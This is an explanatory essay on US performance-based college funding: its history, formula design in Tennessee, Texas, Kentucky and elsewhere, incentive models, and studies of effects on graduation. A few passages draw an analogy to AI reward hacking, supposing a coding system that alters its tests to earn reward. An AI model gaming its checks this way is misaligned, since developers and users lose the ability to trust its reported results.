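# Performance-based college funding as evidence on proxy optimization and oversight

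## How states came to pay colleges by results

Performance-based funding is state funding of colleges that depends partly on measured results, such as the number of degrees a college awards or the share of its students who return for a second year. Supporters often call it outcomes-based funding. They argue that colleges respond to money, so a state that wants more graduates should pay for graduates. Tennessee started the first program in 1979. *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021) found that 41 states had a program at some point between 1997 and 2020.

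More than fifty peer-reviewed studies have examined the effects of performance-based funding. Some test whether more students graduated. Others examine what colleges did when there were easier ways to raise the measured results than teaching better. Those studies are relevant well beyond education, because AI developers also reward their systems for a number that stands in for what the developers want.

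### What states paid for before

Public colleges in the United States pay for teaching mainly with government appropriations and tuition. The State Higher Education Executive Officers Association (SHEEO) adds up both each year. Its release on fiscal 2025, *Despite record $130.7 billion in public higher education appropriations*, reported $12,082 of state and local money and $7,459 of tuition and fees per full-time-equivalent student, which puts the students' share at 38.4 percent. Colleges also have other income, such as research grants and dormitory rents. State appropriations make up roughly 18 percent of all revenue at four-year institutions and nearly half at two-year ones, according to *Innovative Postsecondary Funding Strategies* from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

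Legislatures divide this money largely by habit. The Century Foundation, a think tank critical of performance-based funding, says states usually either adjust last year's budget or apply a formula with inputs such as enrollment growth, credit hours and classroom square footage. Most states factor in the number of students.

Many states based college funding on the number of students enrolled near the start of the semester. NCSL's *Performance-Based Funding for Higher Education* (2014) gives the standard objection, which is that such a formula gives colleges a reason to enroll students, and so keep college accessible, but not necessarily a reason to help them finish. Third Way, a think tank, similarly objected that states were funding "seats in the classroom," and that a college kept the money even if the student failed or withdrew. *The Political Origins of State-Level Performance Funding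 for Higher Education* (Dougherty, Natow and colleagues, 2010) quotes a Tennessee community college official who compared the old formula to "counting warm bodies on the fourteenth day." The objection is a little overstated, because when a student drops out in the first year, the college loses that student's tuition and has one fewer student in the second year's count. But the penalty is weak, since the college can recruit a replacement.

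### Tennessee's bonus and its imitators

Tennessee's answer came from inside higher education. In 1974 staff at the Tennessee Higher Education Commission, the state's coordinating agency for public colleges, began a pilot with foundation money and volunteer campuses. The commission adopted the program in 1979 and first paid out under it in fiscal 1980–81. As Dougherty and colleagues describe it, a college could earn up to 2 percent of its state appropriation by scoring well on five indicators, each worth 20 points out of 100:

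- the share of its eligible programs that held accreditation
- its students' scores on examinations in their major fields
- their scores on a national test of general education
- surveys of students, alumni, employers or community members
- reviews of its programs by outside scholars or practitioners

No indicator counted graduates. Each college competed with its own record and not with its neighbors.

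The colleges helped write these rules, partly because enrollment growth was slowing. Commission officials wanted a new argument for larger budgets, and they wanted to act before the legislature did. One former community college official remembered the message from above as "Higher education will improve or we will improve it for you." Such involvement seems to help a program last. McLendon and Hearn, in *The Resurgent Interest in Performance-Based Funding for Higher Education* (2013), cite a finding by the researcher Joseph Burke that the most stable programs were those in which state higher education officials were most involved. Tennessee's program still runs, with a current ceiling of 5.45 percent, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Quality Assurance Funding* page.

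Payments like these, made on top of the ordinary budget, are called bonus funding, or "1.0" in the research literature. Most states that copied Tennessee in the 1990s kept the bonus to 1 or 2 percent of state funding, according to *Unintended Impacts of Performance Funding on Community Colleges and Universities* (Lahr, Pheatt and colleagues, 2014). The exception was South Carolina, whose legislators wanted to distribute every dollar by results. The plan proved costly and bitterly controversial, and the state gave it up within a few years. Researchers still disagree about how much of its funding the state distributed this way at the peak. Dougherty and colleagues put the figure at 38 percent of state funding in fiscal 1999, while Rosinger and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent in 2002.

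Other states also retreated from performance funding when revenue fell in the early 2000s, since a bonus is easy to cut. Rosinger and colleagues, who count only funded programs, found them in five states in 1997, nine in 2000 and seven in 2005.

### From the bonus to the base

In the revival, Ohio and Indiana in 2009 and Tennessee in 2010 wrote results into the formula for colleges' ordinary budgets, an approach called base funding, or "2.0." A college with poor results can then lose money it was counting on for salaries, whereas under a bonus it only misses out on something extra.

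The stakes, meaning the share of an agent's income that depends on the measure, also grew, though very unevenly. Lahr and colleagues report that about four fifths of base state funding in Ohio and Tennessee depended on performance indicators, against 6 percent in Indiana. Even the high figure overstates the stakes, because the state is only one source of a college's income. *Performance funding for higher education in the United States*, a summary of Dougherty's talk for the Centre for Global Higher Education, puts results-based money at about a quarter of all college revenue in Ohio and Tennessee. For a four-year university that gets the national average of 18 percent of its revenue from the state, Indiana's 6 percent is about 1 percent of total revenue.

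Rosinger and colleagues counted 10 states with funded programs in 2010, 25 in 2015 and 32 in 2020. Most of these programs, like Indiana's, tied a small share of state funds to results. In half of the 2020 programs, the share was less than 7 percent.

SHEEO's *Performance-Based Funding Report*, which has the newest figures, lists 25 states that paid colleges by results in fiscal 2025, down from 29 the year before. This funding totaled about $9.5 billion, up from $6.1 billion in 2020, and Colorado and Texas account for about 70 percent of the increase. Louisiana and Oklahoma had formulas but did not use them because of budget cuts or freezes. No data were available for Arkansas and Indiana, and the report's table omits Connecticut's scheme. Counting policies on paper gives higher totals. In July 2025 the Education Commission of the States' *50-State Comparison* listed 31 states with performance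 measures in their funding policies for two-year colleges and 29 for four-year colleges.

Of the 36 states that had ever adopted performance-based funding, two thirds had dropped it, and many of those had later readopted it, according to Dougherty and Natow's *The Politics of Performance Funding for Higher Education* (2015). The past year has fit this pattern. Indiana's lawmakers cut performance-based funding to zero in their last budget because of a dire forecast that proved false, and the state's higher education commission now wants it restored, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Ball State president questions timing of college performance funding push* (2026). Ball State's president thinks that a state ranking 46th in college funding has more urgent priorities. Wallis (2026), in *Oklahoma rolled out a competitive funding formula for higher ed*, reported that Oklahoma's colleges will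 now compete for a percentage of their state money. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board (2026) recommended a results-based model for universities that would supplement existing funding, not replace it. Penn State (2026) announced that Pennsylvania had adopted the policy "for the first time," although the board of the state's regional universities had adopted it in 2001.

Performance-based funding has spread to Europe as well. Jongbloed and de Gayardon (2023), in *Does Performance-Based Funding Work?*, found some version of it in 21 of 29 higher education systems. They judged that it had worked quite well but conceded that there was little evidence of its impact.

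### Principal, agent, proxy and goal

In economists' terms, the state is a principal, which sets a task and pays for it, and the college is an agent, which does the work and knows more about it than the principal does. The two cooperate, but their interests differ, and Lahr and colleagues identify the agent's better information as the perennial difficulty of oversight. For example, a department chair knows which courses have become easier to pass, but a budget committee in the state capital does not.

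The goal is what the principal wants, in this case people who have learned something useful to themselves and the state. Nobody can measure that directly for every student every year, so the state pays for a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the goal. Enrollment is a proxy, and degrees awarded is a closer one, so the change to performance-based funding moved the payment from one proxy to another.

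Good proxies are hard to find even for services that look simple. The Century Foundation describes a 1938 book by Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, who tried to measure the work of city departments and started with fire departments because those seemed easiest. They found that firefighters spend most of their time on preparation, and that some fires are much harder to put out than others. A city that paid its firefighters per fire extinguished would pay nothing for prevention and too little for difficult fires. Students likewise differ in how likely they are to graduate when they arrive at college.

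Two maxims describe what tends to happen once money depends on a proxy. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Degree counts, for example, may track learning well enough while nothing depends on them. Neither law specifies how fast that link weakens or how much money it takes to weaken it, so the college record is useful as evidence on both.

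The corresponding failure in AI is reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways that don't serve its designers' purpose. For example, a coding system rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might alter the tests.

### Four ways to raise the count

Suppose a state pays a fixed sum per graduate. The number that a college reports depends on how many students enroll, how likely they were to finish anyway, how long the program is, how hard it is to pass, how well the college teaches and advises, and whether the report is true. The state wants to buy better teaching and advising, and may be glad of extra students too. That leaves four ways to raise the count without teaching any better:

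1. Choose easier students, by admitting more of those who were already likely to graduate (selective admission).
2. Award shorter credentials, such as a certificate of a few months where a student might have taken a two-year degree (credential substitution).
3. Lower the standard, so that more students pass and each pass stands for less learning.
4. Misreport the numbers.

A college can do any of the first three openly without breaking a rule, and it may have a legitimate reason to. A short certificate may be what a working adult needs, and a department may drop a requirement because it was pointless. The state cannot tell from the count alone whether the college had such a reason.

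Lahr and colleagues interviewed 222 administrators and department chairs at 18 colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee. The side effects of performance funding they mentioned most often were tighter admissions and weaker academic standards. Some described things that had happened and others things they feared might happen, so the interviews are better evidence that colleges were tempted to make these changes than of how often they made them.

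### A natural experiment with slow subjects

Researchers can compare colleges under performance-based funding with similar colleges outside it because states adopted the policy at different times, with different formulas and different stakes, and some never adopted it. But states didn't adopt it at random, so a comparison has to allow for differences between them. McLendon and Hearn found that states were more likely to adopt the policy if they had more Republicans in the legislature or if their flagship university had raised tuition quickly.

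Studies of performance funding also need to date each state's policy correctly, which is difficult. Rosinger and colleagues compared four earlier datasets and found no state with the policy for which all four gave the same years. In about a fifth of the years in which a state had a policy for four-year colleges, the policy was unfunded. Most national studies had also recorded only whether a state had the policy, so they grouped states with less than 3 percent of funds at stake with states that had 70 percent or more. Dating errors and yes-or-no coding both tend to hide any effect of strong incentives, so a null result from such a study is weaker evidence than it looks.

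Unlike software, colleges answer to governors, legislators, boards, accreditors, students and employers, and many of the people in them care about teaching for its own sake. A university that changes its admissions this year will not see the effect on its count of bachelor's degrees for about four years, while an AI system in training can try thousands of variations in a day without faculty approval. Where colleges learned to raise their degree counts without improving learning, designers of AI rewards have reason to expect the same from their systems, and sooner. Accreditors and faculty may explain why this did not happen at other colleges, and AI systems lack those checks unless someone builds a substitute.

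## Choosing the outcomes, weights and stakes

A state that pays colleges for results has to turn thousands of student records into one dollar figure for each college, and at every step someone decides what counts and for how much. These decisions are easiest to follow in Tennessee, which publishes its calculations and fully reviews its formula every five years. The steps below come from the 2020–25 version. The state took up recommendations for the next one in July 2026, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's web page for the *2026-30 Outcomes-Based Funding (OBF) Formula*.

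### From student records to points

Colleges send in their data, and the commission's staff count each outcome. *Outcomes-Based Funding Formula Update* (Quittmeyer and Veach, 2023) lists ten outcomes for universities and eleven for community colleges. For a university, staff count students who reach 30, 60 and 90 credit hours, degrees at each level, research and service activity, the six-year graduation rate, and degrees per 100 full-time students. For a community college, the credit-hour milestones are lower (12, 24 and 36), and staff also count certificates, transfers to universities, job placements, workforce training, and high school students who take college courses. Because of the milestones, a college earns some funding for students who are still working toward a degree.

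Staff then add premiums, which are extra credit for students the state judges less likely to finish. *Profiles of State Performance-Based Funding Policies* (Kelchen, Ortagus and colleagues, 2019) reports that Tennessee raised its premium for adult and low-income students from 40 percent to 80 percent, with 100 percent for students in both groups. Suppose a university awards 1,000 bachelor's degrees, 300 of them to students in only one group and 100 to students in both. Its adjusted count is 1,000 + (300 × 0.8) + (100 × 1.0), or 1,340. Since 2023–24, degrees in "high-need" fields, mostly science, technology and health care, have also earned a premium.

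The next step is to average three years of adjusted counts, so that one unusual graduating class doesn't disrupt a budget. If chance moves a college's yearly count up or down by about 60 degrees, independently each year, it moves the three-year average by only about 35. Averaging also delays the full effect of any change, because an extra graduate this year adds a third of a degree to each of three successive averages.

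The averages are still in different units. Research funding runs to millions of dollars, while degrees per 100 students is a small number, so staff scale the first down and the second up. The factors are the same for all institutions, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Outcomes-Based Formula Narrative*. Weights for mission, by contrast, differ from one institution to another. A university that concentrates on master's degrees may have no weight on doctorates at all. The points for each outcome are then

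points = three-year average of the adjusted count × scale × mission weight

and a college's outcome points are the sum over all its outcomes. Since scale and weight multiply each other, they jointly set the price of an outcome. A technical change to a scale can therefore alter what a college earns from a doctorate as much as an open change of priorities would.

Outcomes make up 80 percent of the formula. Fixed costs, such as building upkeep, make up 15 percent, and a separate quality program that grew out of the 1979 bonus makes up the remaining 5 percent.

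Finally, the state converts points to dollars. The formula produced $1.35 billion in 2017–18, but the commission typically asks the legislature for only about 67 percent of the formula amount, according to the Tennessee Comptroller (2017). The formula therefore mostly determines each college's share of the total that the legislature sets.

SCORE's *Driving Workforce Opportunity Through the Outcomes-Based Funding Formula*, from a Tennessee education advocacy group, counts 24 components in the state's funding formula and reports a common complaint among college leaders that it is too complicated to drive decisions. That is a serious problem for an incentive, because a dean who can't work out how much funding another graduate brings to the college has no particular reason to act on it.

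### Two colleges and one pool

In Tennessee, a college's share of the money depends on how fast its points grow compared with other colleges'. In a hypothetical example, colleges A and B share a fixed pool of $100 million, and last year they had equal points and payments.

| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Points last year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payment last year | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
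| Points this year | 1,050 | 1,150 |
| Share this year | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| Payment this year | $47.7 million | $52.3 million |

College A improved by 5 percent but lost $2.3 million. In general, if a college starts with share s and its points grow at rate g, while points across all colleges grow at rate G, its new share is s × (1 + g) / (1 + G), so it gains share only if g is larger than G. If the legislature had enlarged the pool by 10 percent, A would have received $52.5 million, and its president would probably not have complained about the formula.

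A shared pool lets the state know in advance what it will spend. It also keeps colleges from losing money when a shock hits them all equally, such as a pandemic that lowers graduation everywhere, because each college's share stays the same.

But the pool also makes each college's funding depend on what the other colleges do. If B's extra growth came from easier examinations, A has lost $2.3 million because it kept its own standards. A also has less reason to tell B about an advising method that works.

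The main alternative is a fixed price per result, which the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *University Performance Based Funding Report* (2026) recommends for the state's universities. For each type of result, a university would receive a set dollar rate multiplied by its three-year average count. The 21-member committee behind the proposal, drawn from the state's public universities and university systems, wanted steady rates so that each university would compete with its own record.

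That arrangement moves the risk from the colleges to the state. Texas recently faced that risk when its community colleges, which already work under an outcomes-based formula, produced more than lawmakers had budgeted for. If the budget is fixed, the state can't keep paying a fixed price per outcome once results exceed the forecast, and the colleges are again sharing a pool. Priest (2026), in *Texas agency suggests performance-based funding for universities*, reported that the board reduced the colleges' incentives at the same meeting where it recommended incentives for universities. Credentials had grown by more than 22 percent, according to The EduLedger's *Texas Looks to Expand Outcomes-Based Funding Despite Recent Budgeting Shortfalls*, yet 42 of the 50 community college districts could expect less state money in fiscal 2027 than in 2026. For three of them, the projected drop was at least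 20 percent.

### Why strong pay for one task can backfire

No funding formula counts everything a college does. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this problem, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates their analysis.

Let m be a college's effort on what the state measures, such as getting students to the end of a degree. Let t be its effort on what the state can't measure, such as teaching them to write well. The state pays b for each unit of m and nothing for t. The staff also care about both tasks for their own sake, and a unit of either is worth 3 to them. Effort gets harder the more of it they do, and the same people do both tasks, so work on one makes the other harder too. The college then chooses t and m to maximize

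b·m + 3(t + m) − (½t² + ½m² + ½tm)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives t = 2 − (2/3)b and m = 2 + (4/3)b. Raising the price b increases effort on the measured task, m, and reduces effort on the other, t. We also assume that the value to the state is t × m, so a degree without learning is worth nothing to it.

| Price b | Unmeasured effort t | Measured effort m | Value t × m |
|---|---|---|---|
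| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A small payment raises the value. At a price of 1.5, the value is back to its starting level, but the state has spent money. At a price of 3, the measure m has tripled and no value is left. Anyone who looks only at m will think the bottom row is the best.

If the state could measure both tasks and paid 0.75 for each, the college would choose 2.5 of each and produce a value of 6.25, more than it would produce at any price for m alone.

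How much of this applies to real colleges depends on the term ½tm, which makes the tasks compete. In practice they may support each other, since advising that helps a student finish a degree may also help that student learn more. If so, the sign of the term changes, and paying for m raises t as well. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of performance-based funding is about that sign, though few of them put it this way.

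The staff's own interest in teaching matters just as much. If the 3 were zero, so that the agent cared only about pay, t would be zero at every positive price. An AI system that developers train on reward alone is closer to this case.

### The cheapest route comes first

The same logic applies to the measured task, because a college can usually raise a count in more than one way. Each extra unit takes some mix of money, staff time, arguments with the faculty and risk of embarrassment. The marginal cost c_r is the dollar value of all of these for the next unit gained by route r. A college that wants the most payment for the least trouble uses each route until c_r equals b, the amount the state pays per unit, and doesn't use a route whose marginal cost starts above b. As b rises from zero, the college first uses the route with the lowest starting marginal cost.

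Suppose the state pays $2,000 per degree. A college can search its records for former students who met every requirement but never applied for their diplomas, at $100 each. It can drop an unpopular statistics requirement, at a cost of $500 in meetings per extra graduate. Or it can hire advisers, at $3,000 per extra graduate. It will do the first two. If the state doubles the payment to $4,000, the college will also hire the advisers, but it won't restore the statistics requirement.

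So higher stakes can produce real improvement without removing the easier responses that came before it. The easiest response can still be worthwhile, since the people with the forgotten diplomas had earned them. Colleges are predicted to start with the responses that take the least money and effort, which has no fixed relation to how much those responses benefit the state. This prediction assumes that colleges know what each response would take and act on it, and complaints about the formula's complexity give some reason to doubt that.

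Tennessee's revisions to its formula show how colleges can gain funding in unintended ways without breaking a rule. As Quittmeyer and Veach explain, universities could earn credit for both an associate degree and a bachelor's degree from the same student. The commission had meant to reward associate degrees only for students who stopped there, so it now counts one only if the student does not return for at least a year. It also removed training hours that community colleges had reported when the teachers were people the colleges had certified as trainers. The fixed-cost component had encouraged colleges to construct new buildings when they could have renovated old ones. The commission rewrote that component and cut its share of the formula from 22 to 15 percent.

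### Near and distant measures

A state can measure a college's performance at any point from the classroom to graduates' careers. The choice affects how soon the state gets the data, how much the college controls the result, and who produces the data.

Colleges can quickly influence how many credit hours students complete, and the results appear within a term or two. But credit hours are also among the easiest measures to inflate, because the college's own instructors decide who passes. Re-enrollment is an even weaker measure, because a student can stay for years and never finish. The Texas committee still wanted to pay for re-enrollment, for the sake of part-time students, but recommended a rate of no more than 25 percent of the combined rates for the credit-hour milestones.

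Degrees take years longer to earn and mean more to employers, but the college still awards them itself. A few states have tried to reward learning more directly. In the 1990s, Missouri paid colleges between $35 and $1,000 for each student who scored above the 50th percentile on a test in the field of study or passed a licensing examination, according to Kelchen and colleagues. It also paid between $10 and $400 for each student who merely took a general education test. The whole program amounted to about 1 percent of appropriations.

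Job placement depends on someone outside the college, because an employer has to hire the graduate. Tennessee measures it crudely, by counting community college graduates who work full time and have made no unemployment insurance claim in the year after graduation. SCORE points out that this can misclassify people who are outside the insurance system or never file a claim, and that it does not account for what the job pays.

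Texas State Technical College is a college system that trains people for trades such as welding and electrical work. Since 2013 the Texas legislature has based the system's instructional funding on what former students go on to earn, an outcome about as far from the classroom as a state can measure. The state takes their wages over five years, subtracts what full-time work at the minimum wage would have paid, estimates what the difference is worth to Texas, and gives the college a share. At $7.25 an hour, a full year's work at the minimum wage pays $15,080. A welder who earns $45,080 a year therefore earns $30,000 a year more than that, or $150,000 more over the five years.

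That figure is attractive because the college can't raise it by passing weak students. An employer will soon find out whether those students can weld. The college also has a reason to close courses that don't lead to jobs and to talk to companies about what they need.

However, the college waits at least five years to see the full result of any change, and by then the dean who made it may be gone. Wages also depend heavily on the local economy. An oil boom raises welders' pay whether or not their instruction improved, a plant closure lowers it, and a campus in a poor county will look worse than an equally good one near Houston. State wage records generally miss people who move away or work for themselves. The minimum wage is also a poor estimate of what these students would have earned without the college, since some, especially older ones, were already earning more, and enrolling people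 with good prospects raises the figure too.

Noise of this kind ought to affect the stakes as well as the choice of measure. In the simplest version of the incentive model, with a single task and a result that equals effort plus luck, the best price is

b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the luck, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and c is how quickly effort gets harder. If r·c·σ² rises from 1 to 3, the best price falls from a half to a quarter. A distant measure may be nearer to what the state wants and still deserve a smaller share of the budget. Texas went the other way with its technical colleges and attached high stakes to a noisy measure.

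A milder way to use earnings is to set a minimum that a degree must meet before it counts. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board proposes to pay universities only for a "credential of value," meaning one whose typical graduate has, within ten years, earned back its cost and overtaken the typical high school graduate in earnings. All bachelor's degrees from Texas public institutions already meet this standard, so for now Texas would be paying for them by number.

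### What states chose in 2026

In July, Indiana's higher education commission approved a formula that pays colleges for completed credentials and adds money for a few extras (Indiana Commission for Higher Education, *Indiana Adopts New Higher Education Funding Formula Focused on Student Outcomes*, 2026). A college earns more, for example, if the program includes work experience that employers value or if tuition has stayed within the commission's recommendation. The commission wanted a formula that was easy to understand, which answers the complaint SCORE heard in Tennessee, but a simpler formula leaves more of what colleges do unmeasured.

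One of the extras in Indiana's formula is for programs that include a smaller credential, which students keep if they leave early. The commission reasons that this makes people more likely to come back and finish. Tennessee went the other way in 2022–23, when it stopped paying its universities separately for associate degrees that students earn on the way to a bachelor's. Indiana's formula would take effect in fiscal 2027–28 if lawmakers restore the money.

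Oklahoma's new formula gives enrollment a weight of 25 percent, retention and completion 30 percent, completion by priority groups such as low-income and adult students 20 percent, and workforce measures 25 percent, according to the Oklahoma State Regents for Higher Education. Research universities, regional universities and two-year colleges each compete only within their own group. According to OK Business Voice, the plan puts 5 percent of base funding at stake in fiscal 2027 and raises that share by 5 points a year to 25 percent.

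The same plan shows that a distant measure can be prominent in a formula yet carry little weight. Graduates' employment and wages, measured one and five years after graduation, make up 20 percent of the workforce category, or 5 percent of the formula. That share amounts to 0.25 percent of a college's base funding in the plan's first year and 1.25 percent at full stakes.

Pennsylvania's legislature started with a small pool of $10 million for Penn State, the University of Pittsburgh and Temple University. Penn State expected a little over $4 million, less than 2 percent of its state education money, though the state had not yet set the final split in July. The formula includes graduation rates, degrees in high-demand fields and affordability, but also how many Pennsylvania students enroll. Performance-based funding was meant to replace enrollment as the proxy, but Oklahoma and Pennsylvania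 have both put it back into their new formulas. Counting enrollment protects access but weakens the incentive to get students to graduation.

The Texas university proposal is the most detailed of the four, and many of its details are meant to prevent side effects. About 60 percent of the money would depend on degrees attained and about 40 percent on progress toward them. A bachelor's degree in a high-demand field would earn 25 percent more than the basic rate. If a student completed at least 24 credit hours at one university, then transferred and graduated elsewhere, the first university would get a quarter of the basic rate, so it would have less reason to hold on to students who would do better at another school. Degrees completed with few surplus credits would earn extra money, although the committee admits that students often accumulate such credits for reasons no university controls.

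The committee would keep the existing formulas alongside the new payments because the proposed rates don't reflect what a program costs to teach. A university funded only by those rates would have a reason to drop expensive programs that the state needs. The new payments aren't certain, since lawmakers would have to find the money in 2027, and Priest reported that state leaders had just told universities to ask for 3 percent less in baseline funding.

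### Western Kentucky and the research universities

Kentucky has had a shared pool for several years. Western Kentucky University (WKU), a regional university, will get $4.4 million in performance money for 2026–27, down from $5.3 million, its fourth fall in a row (Alcaraz-Monje, 2026, *WKU performance funding goes down for the fourth year*). The university blames the funding model, which it believes favors the state's two research universities, the University of Kentucky and the University of Louisville.

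It has a point about the arithmetic, because research universities get a multiplier of roughly 1.5 on some of their results. If a research university and another university each award 1,000 degrees and share $100 million, equal weights give them $50 million each. With a multiplier of 1.5, the research university has 1,500 points to the other's 1,000 and gets $60 million. In the Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education's *Performance Funding Model for the Public Universities* (2026), the two research universities hold 57 percent of the universities' formula totals. The University of Kentucky receives $44.3 million, ten times WKU's amount.

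The multiplier reflects the more expensive laboratories and faculty at research universities. The Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education also designed the funding model partly to even out state funding. In 2015–16, WKU was one of two regional universities funded below the median of their group, and it would have needed another $4.7 million to reach that median, which is more than its whole performance payment now.

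WKU's falling payments don't prove that its results got worse, since College A in the example above lost money while improving. The multiplier alone can't explain four successive falls either, because a constant multiplier lowers a university's share but doesn't make it shrink every year. For payments to keep falling, other universities' weighted results have to grow faster than WKU's, or the rules or the pool have to change. The pool has not grown lately. The state's higher education council asked for an extra $30 million in fiscal 2027 and $45 million in 2028, but the legislature's budget conference provided no increase in either year, according to the Prichard Committee (2026), a Kentucky education advocacy group.

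Kentucky State, Morehead State and Murray State have done worse than WKU. In 2020 they received no performance money, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Kentucky Public Universities and Community Colleges Serving More Low-Income Students*. The center argues that the model's extra weights for low-income students and students of color don't make up for the obstacles they face. A group of legislators and university presidents began reviewing the model in June 2026.

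### Floors under the losses

States often limit how much a college can lose. Kentucky's law defines a "stop-loss provision," which caps the reduction in an institution's funding at a set percentage, and a hold-harmless provision, which protects an amount of money from redistribution. The case for these protections is strong because a college that loses money may have to cut advisers, which could lead it to graduate fewer students and lose more money the next year. Its current students also suffer for results they didn't cause. The protections also limit the damage from bad luck and from a badly chosen weight.

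But a floor weakens the incentive to improve. If neither college A nor college B can fall below 98 percent of last year's payment, the floor raises A's payment from the formula's $47.7 million to $49 million. The difference comes from B, which gets $51 million. A would now have to raise its score from 1,050 points to about 1,105 before it earned another dollar, and it could slip back to 1,000 without losing anything this year. B gets $51 million however many more students it graduates. In a pool of two, the floor therefore removes the incentive at the margin for both colleges. In a larger pool, colleges above the floor can still gain from each other, but each gets a smaller reward for improving.

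The effect is weaker if the floor drops each year, because a college that stays below it keeps losing funding and knows that today's graduates will still count in next year's average. The multitask model also suggests that a weaker incentive may be desirable if the measure is poor, since a desperate college has the strongest reasons to raise its results in the easiest ways.

Another way to protect colleges is to pay each one a flat amount, say $2 million, regardless of results, and have them compete for the rest. Every extra graduate then still brings in money, even at the weakest college. The Kentucky Council on Postsecondary Education asked for a similar arrangement, with a $20 million pool that would give each university an equal minimum payment and the community colleges a separate amount. The money was to come out of any increase in the performance fund, but the legislature didn't increase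 the fund.

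## Testing whether more students graduated

To judge whether a results formula led more students to graduate, researchers have to estimate how many would have graduated without it. An increase after a state adopts a formula isn't enough evidence alone. *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* (Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues, 2021) points out that graduation rates at American public colleges have risen markedly over the past two decades. Many of those colleges had no such formula.

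Most studies test this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Suppose one state adopts a formula, its neighbor does not, and their six-year graduation rates change as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the formula | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| State without it | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

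The estimated effect is 6 − 4, or 2 points. Looking only at the first state would give an estimate of 6 points, while comparing the two states only after adoption would give −8 points.

The estimate of 2 points is right only if the first state's rate would also have risen by 4 points without the formula. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't check it directly, so they compare the two states' rates in earlier years. If the rates moved together for a decade before adoption, the assumption is believable. If the first state was already gaining 2 points on its neighbor in each period, the formula may have done nothing.

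The estimated effect also depends on whether growth is compared in points or percentages. The neighbor's rise from 50 to 54 is 8 percent growth. The same percentage growth would have taken the first state from 40 to 43.2, so the effect is 2.8 points. Ortagus and colleagues use logarithms of degree counts, so they assume that, without performance funding, degree counts would have grown by the same percentage in the states being compared.

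With many colleges and years, researchers put the whole comparison into one equation:

log(degrees) = college baseline + year effect + δ × formula + controls + error

Here "formula" is 1 if the college was under a funded formula that year and 0 if it wasn't, and δ is the estimated effect. Ortagus and colleagues control for enrollment and state money per student, among other things, but a formula may change both. If it produces more degrees by attracting more students, an equation that holds enrollment fixed will miss that gain. They also report estimates without the controls.

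### A fault in the older estimates

When states adopt formulas at different times, this equation uses some states that already have a formula as controls for states that adopt later. This biases the estimated effect on the number of degrees if the effect keeps growing after adoption instead of staying constant.

Suppose a formula adds 10 degrees at each college in its first year, 20 in its second, and so on, and nothing else changes. One state adopts it in 2010 and another in 2015. In the early state, the average gain rises from 30 degrees in 2010–14 to 80 in 2015–19, a change of 50. In the late state, it rises from 0 to 30. With the early state as the control, the estimated effect in the late state is 30 − 50 = −20 degrees per college, even though the formula raised the count in both states every year it was in force.

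This is a serious problem for studies of performance-based funding, because a bachelor's degree takes at least four years and any real effect would probably build up slowly. The solution is to compare each group of adopters only with places that have never adopted or have not adopted yet, estimate the effect separately for each year since adoption, and average only at the end. Ortagus and colleagues reran their analysis with four versions of this approach. They dropped colleges that were already under a formula in 1997 and, in a stricter check, also dropped colleges whose states had since abandoned one. The results were mostly consistent with their original estimates. This makes it less likely that the fault produced the null results, though it doesn't rule that out for every older study.

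### How natural the experiment was

States chose whether to adopt these formulas, and their circumstances at the time could bias the estimates in either direction. According to Third Way's *Lessons Learned*, states where fewer people had degrees were more likely to adopt, and many did so after the Great Recession, when they had cut college budgets deeply and tuition was rising. States that started with fewer degree holders may have caught up anyway, which would make the formulas look more effective than they were, while the budget cuts may have reduced the number of graduates and made the formulas look less effective.

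States also changed other policies at the same time. Ohio and Tennessee both introduced dual enrollment, which lets high school students take college courses, as their new formulas took effect. In 2018 Tennessee began letting adults without a degree attend community college free. A study of Tennessee may cover dozens of colleges over ten years, but it contains only one change of formula, so its estimate also includes the effects of whatever else happened in Tennessee at the time.

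Ortagus and colleagues defend the method by citing earlier research that found only a weak relationship between a state's characteristics and its decision to adopt. They also ran versions of the analysis that gave more weight to the comparison colleges most similar to the adopters. Still, this is only loosely a natural experiment. If a state's degree total tends to drift 3 percent away from its comparison group for unrelated reasons, researchers will notice a 10 percent gain from a formula but will probably miss a 1 percent gain.

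### Ohio and Tennessee

Ohio and Tennessee are the best places to look for an effect, since both tie most of their state funding for colleges to performance. Nicholas Hillman, Alisa Hicklin Fryar and Valerie Crespín-Trujillo studied both states from 2005 to 2015. They found no increase in bachelor's degrees in either state, Inside Higher Ed reported. The only gain was in certificates at Tennessee's community colleges.

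Their result for associate degrees depends on the comparison. The number awarded stayed roughly flat over the decade, but community colleges in both states awarded significantly fewer than those in other states with performance-based funding. Among later reviewers, Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Funding for Higher Education*, list the result as a decrease, while Ortagus and colleagues describe the formulas as unrelated to associate degrees.

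Hillman and his coauthors conceded that both states were still phasing in their formulas during the study and that dual enrollment might have made the results harder to interpret. They also didn't look at retention, the share of students who return the next year.

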